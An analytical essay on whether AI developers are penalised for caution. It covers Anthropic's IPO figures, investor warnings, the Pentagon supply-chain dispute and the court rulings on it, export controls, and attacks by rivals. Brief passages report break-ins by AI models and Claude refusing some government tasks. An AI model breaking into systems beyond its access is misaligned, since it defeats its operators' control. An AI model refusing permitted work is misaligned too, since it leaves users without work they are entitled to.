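Anthropic's accounts show that its revenue rose from $386 million in 2024 to $4.58 billion in 2025, according to Business Today's *Anthropic IPO*. Revenue in the first three quarters of 2026 was $4.7 billion, $11.6 billion and $17.0 billion. US securities rules require an auditor to check the annual accounts in a prospectus, but not the quarterly figures or the run rate.

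In late 2025, investors valued Anthropic at about a third of OpenAI's $500 billion. By the end of May 2026, Anthropic was the most valuable AI start-up, according to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic files for IPO*.

Anthropic's growth shows that a developer known for caution can keep up with its rivals, which rules out the strongest version of the view that competition penalises safety. It does not show that caution helped Anthropic, or even that caution didn't slow its growth, because the company might have grown faster if it had been less cautious.

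Anthropic is also not very cautious in absolute terms. *Anthropic warns AI may pose ‘existential risks to humanity’ in IPO filing* (Wang and Soni, 2026) reports that safety work took about 6% of the computing power Anthropic devoted to AI research in one week in July that it sampled. It released a new Opus model ten days after Amodei published his September essay calling for a slower pace. Customers have therefore rewarded a developer that spends something on safety and still releases models quickly. A developer that held its models back for a year might have fared much worse, and one too cautious to raise the money for a frontier model would not appear in the comparison.

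OpenAI told investors that its growth had accelerated after Astra's launch, despite the Hugging Face break-in and Astra's late release, according to the person who spoke to Reuters. If that is right, customers did little to punish OpenAI for the accident or the delay. This is some evidence against the prediction that an accident hurts the company responsible more than its competitors, since Anthropic's growth slowed in the same quarter. But OpenAI had also cut some of its prices, and Anthropic had disclosed break-ins by its own models that summer.

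### Customers after the Pentagon dispute

In February 2026 President Trump said he had ordered federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's models, after the company refused to let the models be used for mass domestic surveillance or fully autonomous weapons. The Pentagon also designated the company a supply-chain risk.

Contracts with government agencies bring in less than 1% of Anthropic's annual revenue, according to Mint's *Anthropic warns government views of its AI could affect business*. One percent would be $46 million of its 2025 revenue, or $350 million of its revenue in the twelve months to September 2026.

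Losing private customers could do Anthropic much more damage. Nolan (2026) reports in *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction* that the company warned investors the dispute could lead customers to delay or forgo purchases, or to demand extra protection in their contracts. Anthropic also wrote that it "may experience material revenue losses", which doesn't make clear whether it had already lost any revenue.

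Anthropic's business customers did not leave in large numbers. The number spending at least $100,000 a year rose from just over 1,500 at the end of 2025 to 11,900 at the end of September 2026. Anthropic reported net revenue retention of about 900%, according to Kahawatungu's *Anthropic S-1 IPO Filing* (2026), which means that customers who were already paying a year earlier were together spending about nine times as much, even after accounting for those who had left. In the second quarter, the first full one after Trump's order, revenue grew by 145%.

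Growth that fast can hide a large loss. Suppose the dispute reduced Anthropic's second-quarter revenue by a tenth. Without the dispute, revenue would have grown by 172% to $12.8 billion, instead of reaching $11.6 billion. No outsider could tell from the accounts that $1.3 billion was missing. Anthropic's contracts with defence suppliers would be better evidence, because these customers had the most reason to leave. Comparing them with similar firms outside the defence industry would show whether they did.

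In June, the Commerce Department restricted exports of Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5, and the company complied by switching both models off for all customers for a time. Any sales it lost as a result are poor evidence of a penalty for caution because, according to Semafor's *Anthropic’s conflict with Washington complicates its IPO*, the White House was worried that users could get around Fable 5's safeguards, and Anthropic had dismissed this concern.

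### Other reasons to buy Claude

Much of Anthropic's growth came from Claude Code, a tool that writes software. Anthropic introduced it in May 2025, and by September it was bringing in over $500 million a year, according to Forbes Ukraine's *Anthropic підняла оцінку до $183 млрд після інвестраунду на $13 млрд*. Axios' *Anthropic IPO storylines to watch* (2026) instead credits the company's lead largely to its early focus on business customers. Neither explanation requires customers to care about safety, though a reputation for safety may have helped Anthropic win business customers.

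Customers pay more for Claude than for the cheapest alternatives. On Vercel, a platform for software developers, open models handled more than half of the text traffic in August 2026, but Anthropic received nearly two-thirds of the spending, according to Yeni Şafak's *Anthropic IPO faces commoditization risks*. Customers may be paying extra for better code, reliability or trust in the company, and spending figures can't separate these reasons.

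The same article reports that models less than six months old brought in over 80% of Anthropic's revenue in a recent quarter. This suggests that capability matters more to customers than the company's reputation for care. Its older models share that reputation and have a longer record, so they should have kept more of their sales if customers were paying mainly for it. Many customers may simply switch to whatever is newest, but that also suggests that capability matters more to them. A developer that depends so heavily on new models could lose far more in sales from a long delay than it spends on the safety work itself.

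Anthropic's growth slowed to 47% in the third quarter. thezvi attributes this partly to weaker models, as users disliked Opus 4.7, 4.8 and 5 while Astra impressed them, and partly to Anthropic's data retention terms for Fable. If Anthropic keeps this data to detect misuse, the sales it lost over the terms are a penalty for safety. Some of the slowdown may also be a delayed effect of moving product engineers to security work that spring. Prices were also falling, with a fivefold cut by OpenAI in July and a 20% cut to the price of Opus in September.

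A further complication is that a developer short of computing power has to ration its service or pay more, however safe its models are. In the third quarter, Anthropic bought $5 billion of computing at short notice, at much higher prices than it pays under long contracts. According to the German market report *Anthropic-IPO*, the company gives this as the main reason for its $567 million operating loss that quarter.

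### Anthropic's warnings to investors

Anthropic's prospectus, made public in October 2026, gives reasons both to believe and to doubt that safety pays. Wang and Soni, who saw a draft, report that it called safety work "resource-intensive" and said its returns were unclear, but also said the company believed "the market will reward it". According to Yeni Şafak, Anthropic also warned that its models might improve more slowly than those of rivals that don't accept similar limits for safety.

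Anthropic also warned that its models' abilities might advance faster than its safety measures because its success depends on having the best models, according to *Anthropic's IPO outlines AI's extraordinary risks* (Mills, 2026). thezvi infers that Anthropic will not slow down unless the whole industry does, and that it expects to lose to its rivals if it fails to automate the development of its own models. This is consistent with Amodei's case for a coordinated slowdown.

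*Anthropic IPO filing warns of ‘political backlash’ over AI safety* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Anthropic also warned investors that its public positions on AI safety could bring "heightened scrutiny, political backlash, or disproportionate regulatory action". The company listed investigations, selective enforcement, worse treatment in government contracts and visa trouble for its staff as risks, but said it expected to keep speaking out on AI policy. The warning concerns advocacy more than safety spending, which fits the view that critics penalise Anthropic for something other than its safety work.

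Sources disagree about whether shareholders will support Anthropic's safety work. Straight Arrow News' *Going public puts Anthropic’s safety mission under new pressure* predicts that analysts could see the company as slow and too safe if OpenAI released a more powerful chatbot first. The Korea Times' *Will Anthropic's IPO lead to better AI regulation?* (2026) argues that investors could press for independent audits of safety controls, since they stand to lose money when those controls fail.

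Shareholders' interests support both predictions. Shareholders have good reason to want Anthropic to prevent accidents that would damage the company. But they can lose no more than the value of their shares, so they have little reason to pay extra to prevent a disaster whose costs would fall mostly on other people. Anthropic warned that the whole insurance industry might be unable to cover a catastrophe caused by AI, according to CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks*.

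Shareholders also have limited power to stop safety spending. According to Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the company must by law balance shareholders' financial interests against its stated public purpose and the interests of the people it affects. Its seven founders control 50.1% of the votes on most matters, and a trust with no financial stake elects most of the board. Shareholders can't vote the founders out, but those who dislike a delay for safety can sell, which would lower the share price and make it harder for the company to raise money or pay staff in shares.

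### The flotation

On 18 November 2026 Anthropic sold 980 million shares at $83 each, having planned to sell 825 million at $70 to $78. The shares opened the next day at $111.50 and closed at $97.17, 17% above the offer price. On the second day they briefly fell to $83 and closed at about $88.50, according to NDTV Profit's *Anthropic Wipes Out Post-IPO Spike* (2026). The technology-heavy Nasdaq Composite had its worst week in more than six years that week.

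Press reports valued the company at anything from $1.1 trillion to $2 trillion, partly because the price moved and partly because they counted different shares. About 13.2 billion shares existed after the sale, according to Freedom Bunker's *Anthropic IPO Prices At $83, Raises A Record $107 Billion* (2026). A "fully diluted" count adds another 4.9 billion that employees may receive through options and stock awards, or that the company has set aside for future awards. Freedom Bunker is a weak source, but multiplying its share counts by the price reproduces the totals that other outlets published:

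| Moment | Price | Existing shares | Fully diluted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Offer | $83.00 | $1.10 trillion | $1.50 trillion |
| First trade | $111.50 | $1.47 trillion | $2.02 trillion |
| First day's close | $97.17 | $1.28 trillion | $1.76 trillion |
| Second day's close | about $88.50 | $1.17 trillion | $1.60 trillion |

Two reports value Anthropic at $1.5 trillion but use different share counts and prices. WGCU's *Investors scramble for a piece of AI giant Anthropic in blockbuster IPO* (2026) uses the fully diluted share count at the offer price, while *Anthropic's blockbuster debut tests Wall Street's faith in AI boom* (2026) counts only existing shares at their first-day peak. The price per share is a better guide to whether the company gained value. In May, investors paid the equivalent of $58.90 a share, which valued the company at $965 billion. The offer price was 41% above that share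 price, and the second day's close was 50% above it.

Anthropic's candour about danger did not keep buyers away. Its section on risks runs to almost 70,000 words, more than four times as long as the one Meta published when it went public. Anthropic's valuation had earlier risen from $183 billion in September 2025 to $965 billion in May 2026, even though, according to Liberal.gr's *Η Anthropic προσπαθεί να φτάσει την OpenAI*, many Republican investors regarded the company as politically hostile in October 2025.

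Investors lowered their estimates of Anthropic's value before the sale, but the timing suggests they did so for reasons other than safety. In early October, about three weeks after Amodei called for a slowdown, prospective buyers still thought the company might be worth as much as $2 trillion, according to The Paypers. They lowered their estimate to around $1.5 trillion after Anthropic briefed them on its finances, and lowered it again after the Nasdaq 100 fell 6.4% on 5 November.

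A successful sale is still a poor measure of what investors think of safety. Some probably bought because they feared missing a rare chance to own part of a leading AI company. One firm expected index funds, which buy whatever is in the index, to take up to 30% of the shares on offer by the end of the year. Nvidia, Google, Microsoft and other technology companies bought another $26 billion worth privately, and several of them also gain from Anthropic's growth because they supply it with chips or computing power.

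OpenAI has delayed its IPO, and Altman said the reason was the need to address safety concerns. Yeni Şafak reports that the company also wanted to see how the market received Anthropic. If safety was the real reason, the delay is an investment in safety that could cost OpenAI a lot of money or even earn it some, depending on share prices in 2027.

### Staff

Semafor judged in June 2026 that most of Anthropic's conflicts with Washington had strengthened the company's reputation among the engineers it was trying to recruit. This supports Amodei's claim that responsible practices attract staff, but it is one outlet's impression rather than hiring data.

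Anthropic's hiring record is hard to interpret because the value of its shares would give people a strong reason to join and stay even if they cared nothing about safety. Employees' options, with an average purchase price of $2.91, were worth about $142 billion at the offer price, and stock awards they had not yet fully earned were worth another $89 billion. Together these come to more than $40 million for each of the company's roughly 5,300 staff, although individual holdings vary widely and former employees may hold some of the options.

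Counts of moves between companies can also mislead. If Alder hires 40 people from Birch in a year and Birch hires 10 from Alder, Alder looks four times as attractive. But if Alder made 400 hires in total and Birch made 100, each took a tenth of its recruits from the other, and the difference only reflects Alder's faster hiring. More convincing evidence would come from people who held offers from both companies at similar pay, or from a rise in departures after a company weakened a safety commitment.

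Some staff leave because they think a careful company is not careful enough. Jacob Coxon, a researcher who quit Anthropic in September, spoke at a protest outside its headquarters on its first day of trading and called for a ban on AI that improves itself. An open letter that week accused the company of a "reckless attempt to amass power", according to the Hindustan Times article *Anthropic's Mega IPO Lives Up to Wall Street Hype*. A developer that recruits people by promising safety is likely to employ more people who will object publicly when they think it has broken that promise. This is a drawback of having a reputation for safety, but it pushes the company to spend more on safety.

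### Separating safety from everything else

Economists often use event studies to test how investors react to news. They estimate how much a share would usually move given the market's movement that day, and subtract this from how much it actually moved. Suppose a share normally rises 1.5% for every 1% rise in the market. If the market gains 2% and the share gains 7% on the day its company announces a delay, 3 points of the gain are expected and the other 4 are unexplained. The unexplained part of the jump in Anthropic's shares on the day of its training delay would include the effect of the index funds' purchases.

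A single announcement would be weak evidence even without the index funds. If a share normally has unexplained movements of 5%, detecting an average effect of 2% at the usual threshold of statistical significance takes about 24 separate announcements. Anthropic has not been on the market long enough to provide that many. Investors in Google and Meta react mostly to news about advertising and other businesses, so their share prices are a poor measure of the effect of AI safety decisions.

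An experimenter could measure what businesses will pay for safety by offering them a choice between two models that differ only in price and in one safeguard. If half of them choose the safer model when it costs 10% more, the typical buyer values the safeguard at about 10% of the price. Repeating the test with different safeguards would show whether Dafoe's distinction holds in practice. If it does, buyers will pay a good deal for protection against leaks of their own secrets and much less for a filter that protects strangers. The purchases would have to be real, because people tend to overstate what they would pay when the question is hypothetical.

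Comparing independent safety ratings with sales is easier but less informative, because there are so few companies. If sales had nothing to do with safety, the safest of four developers would still have a one in four chance of selling the most. A perfect match between the two rankings would be stronger evidence, since only one of the 24 possible orders gives it, but differences in coding ability or computing supply could also produce it. Following each company over time would be more useful, because it could show whether sales change after a safety rating does, while models and prices stay roughly the same. Developers now release new models and change their prices so often that such periods are short.

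## Whether the US government penalised Anthropic for its safety limits

The US government's dispute with Anthropic has produced better evidence about motives than the company's sales or share price, because courts can make officials explain their decisions, while customers and investors rarely have to. Two federal courts have examined the dispute, and they disagree about why the government acted.

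### From a contract to a ban

The fullest account is the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), in which Judge Rita Lin relied mainly on undisputed facts. US defence and intelligence agencies began using Anthropic's model Claude in 2024. The Pentagon gave Anthropic a Top Secret facility clearance after 18 months of vetting, and in July 2025 awarded the company a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million. The military used a special version, Claude Gov, under looser terms than ordinary customers get. These allowed offensive cyber operations, for example, but always ruled out mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare.

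In autumn 2025 the Pentagon discussed putting Claude on its GenAI.mil platform, and told Anthropic to replace all its restrictions with a clause allowing "all lawful uses". Anthropic agreed to drop most of them but kept two, on lethal autonomous warfare and surveillance. In emails to Emil Michael, the under secretary who negotiated for the Pentagon, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that Claude was not yet reliable enough for lethal autonomous warfare, and that AI allows kinds of surveillance that lawmakers did not anticipate when they wrote existing laws. He also offered several times to help the Pentagon switch to another supplier.

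On 9 January 2026 Pete Hegseth, who heads the Pentagon and uses the title Secretary of War, ordered officials to put this clause in every contract for AI services. That month Amodei published an essay calling for "bright red lines" on surveillance and autonomous weapons, and the press started to report on the negotiations.

Hegseth met Amodei on 24 February. He called Anthropic's concerns understandable, but said the Pentagon had many other suppliers that had never raised them. He gave the company until 5 p.m. on 27 February to accept the clause. If it refused, he would designate it a supply-chain risk, or he might use the Defense Production Act to declare it essential to national security and force it to supply Claude without the limits. Amodei refused publicly on 26 February, writing that Anthropic "cannot in good conscience" give the Pentagon the access it wanted.

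The government took four measures in the next five days:

| Date | Measure | Whom it covered |
|---|---|---|
| 27 February | President Trump's post ordering agencies to stop using Anthropic's technology | Every federal agency |
| 27 February | Hegseth's post forbidding "any commercial activity" with Anthropic | Every company that does business with the military |
| 3 March | Designation under 10 U.S.C. § 3252 | Suppliers to the Pentagon's national security systems |
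| 3 March | Designation under 41 U.S.C. § 4713 | The Pentagon's systems and its contractors' defence work |

Hegseth's post went much further than the designations. Mayer Brown (2026), a law firm, explained that the contract clauses behind the § 3252 designation cover only defence contracts and leave contractors free to deal with Anthropic in their other business. Trump's post also applied to non-defence agencies. The Treasury and the Federal Housing Finance Agency announced they were ending all use of Anthropic's products, and one Anthropic partner switched to a competing model for its work with the Food and Drug Administration.

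### Judge Lin's finding of retaliation

Anthropic sued on 9 March. On 26 March Lin suspended all of these measures except the § 4713 designation, which only another court could review. She called the government's conduct "classic illegal First Amendment retaliation" (quoted in Techdirt's *Hegseth’s War On Anthropic Encounters The First Amendment*). She gave final judgment for Anthropic on 27 August. By then she had the completed official record of the decision (Lee, Ramsden and Baptista, 2026).

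The First Amendment protects speech from government punishment. A company that claims retaliation must show that its speech was protected, that the government's response would deter an ordinary speaker from continuing, and that the speech was a substantial motive for the response. If it does, the government can still win by proving that it would have done the same without the speech. This last step is close to the test for a penalty, which also depends on what would have happened otherwise.

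Lin took much of her evidence of motive from the officials' own words. Hegseth's post accused Anthropic of arrogance, "sanctimonious rhetoric" and "corporate virtue-signaling". The Pentagon's whole analysis of the risk was a four-page memo that Michael wrote on 2 March, one business day after Hegseth had announced the outcome. In it Michael traced the growing risk to four things:

- Anthropic's insistence on terms stricter than the law.
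- Its supposed demand for a role in approving operations.
- Its "increasingly hostile manner through the press".
- Its leaders' questions about the use of Claude during active military operations.

Lin rightly treated the remarks about the press as direct evidence of retaliation. But Michael put the contract terms first, so the memo also supports the government's claim that the refusal itself mattered.

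The government argued that it would have seen the same risk if Anthropic had refused quietly. Lin replied that the two limits had been in force for two years while officials praised Claude, and that nobody had mentioned a supply-chain risk until the dispute became public. The government had also said it feared secret tampering whatever the contract allowed. Lin took this as a concession that accepting the clause would not have protected Anthropic. On 4 March, a day after the designation, Michael emailed Amodei that the two sides were "very close here". Lin inferred that officials were punishing the company in public while still hoping to make a deal in private.

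Lin's reasoning is weakest on Hegseth's ultimatum. He threatened the designation two days before Amodei's public refusal and tied the threat to the contract clause. Whatever the government's lawyers said later, he probably would not have designated Anthropic if it had accepted the clause by the deadline. Anthropic's public criticism may also have been necessary for the designation, because Hegseth made his threat after weeks of press coverage. Lin needed to rely only on that criticism to rule for Anthropic.

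She also had other evidence that sabotage was not a realistic fear. Michael had warned that Anthropic might disable or alter Claude during a military operation. Anthropic's witnesses explained that once a model is running on the Pentagon's systems, the company cannot access it or see what the military asks it, and cannot replace it until the Pentagon has tested and approved the new version. The government offered no evidence to the contrary. By 24 March Michael had stopped mentioning interference during an operation and wrote only about the danger of tampered updates. In April senior White House officials discussed working with Anthropic on its new Mythos model, which they would be very unlikely to do if they thought the company was a saboteur.

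There is still a simpler worry that Claude might refuse a lawful task when the military needed it. Michael said Anthropic's leaders told him in December that the Pentagon would have to call the company in real time to get an exception to one of its limits. A commander has good reason to dislike that arrangement even if he fully trusts Anthropic.

In her order, Lin also found that Hegseth's § 3252 designation violated that statute. The law deals with the risk that "an adversary" will sabotage or subvert a system, and she read it as aimed at covert acts rather than open disagreement over a contract. It also required Hegseth to explain to Congress which milder measures he had considered, and he had not done so. The Pentagon's rules called for the under secretary for intelligence to assess the risk, but Michael, who was negotiating with Anthropic at the time, provided the assessment instead.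 The government conceded that no law allowed Hegseth to bar contractors from all commercial activity with the company.

However, Lin rejected Anthropic's separate claim that Trump had exceeded his constitutional powers. Under her judgment, the Pentagon can still end its contracts with Anthropic by lawful means and buy AI from other companies.

### The D.C. Circuit's ruling for the Pentagon

Anthropic needed a second case because Congress gave the D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington, exclusive power to review designations under § 4713, according to Dorf on Law's *Is the Government Punishing Anthropic for Speech?* (2026). Section 4713 is part of the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018. On 8 April the court refused to suspend the designation while it considered the case. The three judges weighed a "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private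 company" against judicial interference in how the military obtains vital AI during a conflict, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*.

On 25 September the court upheld the designation by two votes to one. MeriTalk reports that Judge Gregory Katsas, joined by Judge Neomi Rao, found "ample support" for the Pentagon's view that continuing to use Claude was a security risk. Anthropic had trained some restrictions into Claude, and Claude had refused some tasks for government users. The two sides had also disagreed about whether the contract allowed the use of Claude in an overseas operation. Katsas wrote that Anthropic was "willing and able" to use training to enforce its contract terms, and that the Pentagon could therefore reasonably fear that a defence system would "fail to engage" when needed.

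The ruling depends on a broad reading of § 4713. The law covers the risk that someone will sabotage a product or otherwise "manipulate" it to "deny" or disrupt its operation. According to CCIA's *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026), the majority took "manipulate" to mean to arrange, operate or control with skill, and "deny" to mean to decline to grant. On this reading, a supplier with no bad motive can be a supply-chain risk if it openly builds a limit into its product and will not remove it.

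Katsas also rejected the claim of retaliation. In his view, the Pentagon excluded Anthropic because it refused a contract term that the department considered essential, not because of its advocacy on AI policy. All three judges had similarly described Anthropic's refusal as the impetus for the designation in their April order, which The Volokh Conspiracy's *D.C. Circuit Declines to Stay Department of War's "Supply-Chain Risk" Designation* (2026) reproduces.

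Lin had considered similar incidents and given them little weight. They are weak evidence that Claude Gov would fail in combat. The refusals she discussed occurred in 2025 at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, which was using the ordinary commercial Claude. Anthropic worked promptly to fix the problem. The dispute over the military operation began when an Anthropic executive, talking to a software supplier, questioned the use of Claude. Amodei then told the Pentagon that the company had no objection.

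Still, Katsas was right that a developer can build its limits into a model before delivering it. Lin's finding that Anthropic had no technical means of enforcing its terms mostly concerned models the Pentagon already had. For new models, she answered that the Pentagon tests each one and had not shown why its tests would miss a problem. Neither court had much evidence on whether such tests would reveal a refusal that occurs only in rare combat situations.

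Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label* reports that Rao called the technology "a fundamental black box" at the hearing in May. That is true of every large AI model, so it can't explain why the Pentagon excluded Anthropic in particular. The government conceded in Lin's court that Claude is technically no riskier than other such models. Anthropic differed because it insisted on limits and argued for them in public.

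Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented, arguing that Congress wrote the law to counter sabotage by foreign adversaries and similar threats, not to cover a US company that openly builds safety restrictions into its products. Under the majority's reading, she warned, a contractor must "agree to the Secretary's demands or risk being designated a national security threat". CCIA, a trade association that had filed a brief supporting Anthropic, notes that her dissent dealt entirely with the meaning of the statute. The dissent therefore did not support Anthropic's claim that the Pentagon had punished the company for speaking out.

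### Why the courts disagree

| | Judge Lin | D.C. Circuit majority |
|---|---|---|
| Measures under review | Both posts, the agencies' orders and the § 3252 designation | The § 4713 designation |
| Must the supplier be hostile? | Yes | No |
| Main reason for the measures | Anthropic's public criticism | Its refusal of a contract term |
| Chance to respond | Too late, because Anthropic had no hearing beforehand | Sufficient, because the Pentagon gave prompt notice and a way to contest the decision |
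| Result | Unlawful and permanently blocked | Lawful and still in force |

Part of the disagreement comes from the wording of the two laws. Section 3252 refers to an adversary who might "subvert" a system, while § 4713 uses the more neutral "manipulate". A supplier that openly insists on its terms fits "manipulate" better than "subvert", though Henderson read § 4713 as covering only deliberate subversion by deceptive means.

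The courts also reviewed different measures. Lin had to judge the two posts, which contain most of the insults and the most extreme orders. A fear that Claude might fail in a weapon system could justify keeping it out of weapon systems, but not barring a company that sells boots to the army from using Claude in its accounts department, as Hegseth's post did if read literally. The D.C. Circuit reviewed only the narrower designation, for which an operational reason is much more plausible.

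The two courts also had different evidence. Lin could look beyond the Pentagon's record of its decision when deciding the constitutional claims, and Michael's "very close" email came from outside that record. Appeals courts that review an agency's decision directly usually work from the agency's record. The D.C. Circuit also said that it owed the Pentagon more deference because the case involved national security. Political outlook may have played some part. The Washington Examiner's *Anthropic loses bid to block Pentagon’s ‘supply chain risk’ designation* points out that Trump appointed both Katsas and Rao, though that doesn't make their reasoning wrong.

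These differences don't fully explain the conflicting findings on motive. Hegseth made both designations on the same day as part of the same decision, so he is unlikely to have had entirely different reasons for them. The most plausible account is that he had both motives. Anthropic's refusal started the conflict, and its public criticism made the response harsher and much wider than a dispute over contract terms alone would have.

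The litigation continues. Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit on 13 October to rehear the case. The government opposed the request on 18 November, arguing that the case raises no legal questions of broad significance, and the request was then still pending, according to Foretek (2026). National Law Review advises defence contractors to treat the § 4713 designation as binding in the meantime, despite Anthropic's victory in California.

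### Lawful measures can still be penalties

Whether the government broke the law is a separate question from whether it penalised Anthropic for investing in safety. The D.C. Circuit's ruling went against Anthropic, but it supports the claim that the company was penalised for its safety limits more directly than Lin's ruling does. On Katsas's account, Anthropic lost its place in defence work because it would not remove two limits it considered necessary to prevent harm, while on Lin's, the main cause was what Anthropic said in public about those limits.

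The two accounts imply different outcomes if Anthropic had behaved differently:

| If Anthropic had | On Lin's account | On the D.C. Circuit's account |
|---|---|---|
| Refused the clause but kept quiet | It might have lost the contract, but the government would not have designated it | The Pentagon would have designated it anyway |
| Accepted the clause but criticised the Pentagon in public | The government might have punished it anyway | The Pentagon would not have designated it |

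Both accounts describe regulatory retaliation, which can be a response to a firm's safety limits or to its statements about safety. The legal concept Lin applied is narrower because it covers only retaliation for speech. The motive also matters for how other developers should interpret the case. An official who excludes Claude to keep a weapon system reliable is acting deliberately but isn't trying to make an example of Anthropic, as Lin found that Hegseth and Trump were.

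A simple refusal to buy would have been different again. The Pentagon may want a tool without limits, just as a company may want a cheaper one, and a supplier that won't provide it should expect to lose the sale. Amodei had already accepted that loss when he offered to help the Pentagon change suppliers. Joel Thayer of the America First Policy Institute, who filed a brief supporting the Pentagon, argues in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling* (2026) that Lin gave too little weight to the uncertainty created when a vital supplier keeps control over lawful military uses. Lawfare thought the designation legally unsound but acknowledged that Claude raised real concerns about the supplier's reliability. These are good arguments for buying from someone else, and they give the Pentagon some reason to keep Claude out of systems that other contractors build for it, but they give the Treasury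 no reason to stop using Claude.

The best test would be to compare Anthropic with another supplier that quietly refused the same clause. Such a case may be hard to find, since Hegseth said that many other suppliers had never raised these concerns. The closest case is OpenAI, which announced a deal with the Pentagon within hours of the break with Anthropic, reportedly with its own "safety layer". If that layer had imposed the same two limits just as firmly, the limits could not explain why the Pentagon treated the companies differently. In a memo to his staff, Amodei dismissed the layer as "safety theater". If he was right, OpenAI gave up limits that Anthropic insisted on, and those limits remain a good explanation for the different treatment.

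In the same memo Amodei gave three reasons for the government's hostility: Anthropic had not supported Trump, had supported AI regulation, and had kept to its limits. Trump's post, which called Anthropic a "radical left, woke company", fits the first reason. But political dislike had not prevented the $200 million agreement, and Michael was still trying to reach a deal in March. The dislike probably made the punishment harsher, but it doesn't explain why the conflict began when it did.

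### When officials find safeguards too weak

In June 2026, the Commerce Department imposed export controls that led Anthropic to switch off Fable 5 and Mythos 5 for a time. The government's stated reason was that users could get around Fable 5's safeguards, which was almost the opposite of its objection in February that Claude was too restricted. The two complaints are compatible, because a government can want unrestricted tools for its own forces and strong safeguards on what everyone else can use.

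If the department's stated reason was the real one, the controls penalised Anthropic for safeguards that were too weak. The department would then have had no reason to act if Anthropic had spent more on Fable 5's safeguards and made them hard to bypass. A rule like this rewards investment in safety, because a developer with better safeguards can keep selling while competitors with weaker ones cannot. It also resembles the compulsory testing that Amodei has proposed.

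Amazon reportedly raised the concern about the safeguards. It had little reason to invent a problem, since it supplies Anthropic with computing power, although it also sells AI models of its own. If the warning did come from Amazon, Anthropic did not bring the controls on itself by being open about its safety testing. That openness could have backfired, because a developer that tests its models thoroughly and publishes the results gives officials more to use against it than a secretive one does.

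After February, Anthropic had reason to suspect that the government was applying the rule unfairly, even if the rule itself was fair. The most useful comparison is with OpenAI, which the government asked to limit GPT-5.6. The request is evidence that officials were not concerned only about Anthropic's models. But a company can negotiate over a request, or refuse it, more easily than it can a legal restriction. The harsher treatment of Anthropic may reflect hostility left over from the Pentagon dispute, a greater danger from its models, or less cooperation from the company, which had dismissed the White House's concern, according to Semafor. To tell these explanations apart, an outsider would need test results showing how easily users could bypass each company's safeguards, and a record of what officials first asked each company to do.

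The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces US consumer-protection and competition law, has opened an inquiry that covers the industry more evenly. An FTC official confirmed to Reuters on 30 September that it includes Anthropic, OpenAI and other developers. Companies under investigation have to pay lawyers and use managers' time, but an inquiry that covers careful and careless developers alike gives neither an advantage. It could still penalise caution if the commission acted only against Anthropic over faults that its competitors shared, or help a careful developer if the commission found fewer faults there than elsewhere.

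### What each measure penalised

| Measure | Best explanation | Kind of loss |
|---|---|---|
| Loss of the Pentagon's own business | Refusal of a contract term | A forgone sale that Anthropic accepted |
| § 4713 designation | The safety limits, which Anthropic refused to drop | A sanction for safety limits, upheld so far |
| § 3252 designation | The safety limits and public criticism | A sanction for both, struck down |
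| Ban across federal agencies | Public criticism, with some political hostility | A sanction mainly for speech, struck down |
| Ban on contractors' commercial dealings | Public criticism | A sanction mainly for speech, struck down |
| Export controls on Fable 5 and Mythos 5 | Inadequate safeguards | Probably a penalty for too little safety |
| Request to limit GPT-5.6 | Concern about the model's risks | No penalty for caution |
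| FTC inquiry | Industry-wide scrutiny | No penalty for caution so far |

The evidence that the government penalised Anthropic for its safety limits is strongest for the two bans. Claude's reliability in combat does not explain why the government told civilian agencies and unrelated businesses to stop using it, and the officials who gave the orders attacked the company's attitude and beliefs when they did so. The § 4713 designation is harder to judge, because either Anthropic's refusal or the Pentagon's operational worry would be enough to explain it. The conclusion about the export controls is the least certain, because no court has examined the officials' motives and the government treated OpenAI more gently.

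Anthropic's statements did more than its spending on safety to bring on the widest of these measures. Trump and Hegseth did not object to its testing, security or research. The Pentagon had been pressing Anthropic in private to drop its limits since autumn 2025, but threatened a designation only after the dispute became public. A developer could conclude that it is safer to keep its limits and say little. Lin worried about this effect, and 38 employees of major AI companies had warned her that the government's measures would discourage experts from discussing AI's risks.

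Silence would not help with § 4713, however. Katsas relied on Anthropic being both willing and able to enforce its terms through training. The Pentagon would have had less reason to fear that a system would fail if the developer had written the same two limits into its contract but could not make its model obey them. As long as the ruling stands, a developer that sells to the US military therefore takes a greater legal risk if it can enforce its limits than if it only writes them into the contract.

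## Whether rival companies attack or pressure cautious developers

A rival company can hurt a careful competitor by criticising it in public, paying to defeat politicians who support safety laws, or taking the business it loses. It can also release a less careful product, leaving the competitor to decide whether to follow. Companies or their leaders have done most of these things since 2025, but it is much less clear whether they did so because a competitor spent more on safety.

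### Public attacks

The best-known attack came from a government official, David Sacks. In October, Clark (2025) wrote in *Technological Optimism and Appropriate Fear* that something complex happens inside AI systems that nobody can fully explain or predict, and called this "inherently very scary". A day later, Sacks accused Anthropic of regulatory capture, as Pietsch reported. Clark called the attack "perplexing" and said that Anthropic was "extremely lined up" with the administration in many areas, according to The Decoder's *Trump's AI advisor accuses Anthropic of "regulatory capture"*.

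Sacks had money in the AI industry but did not run a competing developer. He sold holdings in Amazon, Meta and xAI, but he and his firm kept more than 400 investments in technology companies with ties to AI, according to Michigan Public (2025). Fortune (2025) reports that the *New York Times* concluded he had "positioned himself to personally benefit" from his government role, which he denies. An investor in many start-ups would gain from lighter state regulation regardless of how much Anthropic spent on safety.

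One actual rival, Elon Musk, who runs the developer xAI, joined in. When the investor Reid Hoffman, whose firm has a stake in Anthropic, defended the company as "one of the good guys", Sacks attacked Hoffman, and Musk added "Indeed". Nolan (2025), in *Reid Hoffman rallies behind Anthropic in clash with Trump administration*, notes that Hoffman had left xAI off his list of companies trying to build AI responsibly. Hoffman had also criticised unnamed developers whose chatbots "sometimes go full-fascist", so Musk may simply have been annoyed on his own company's behalf.

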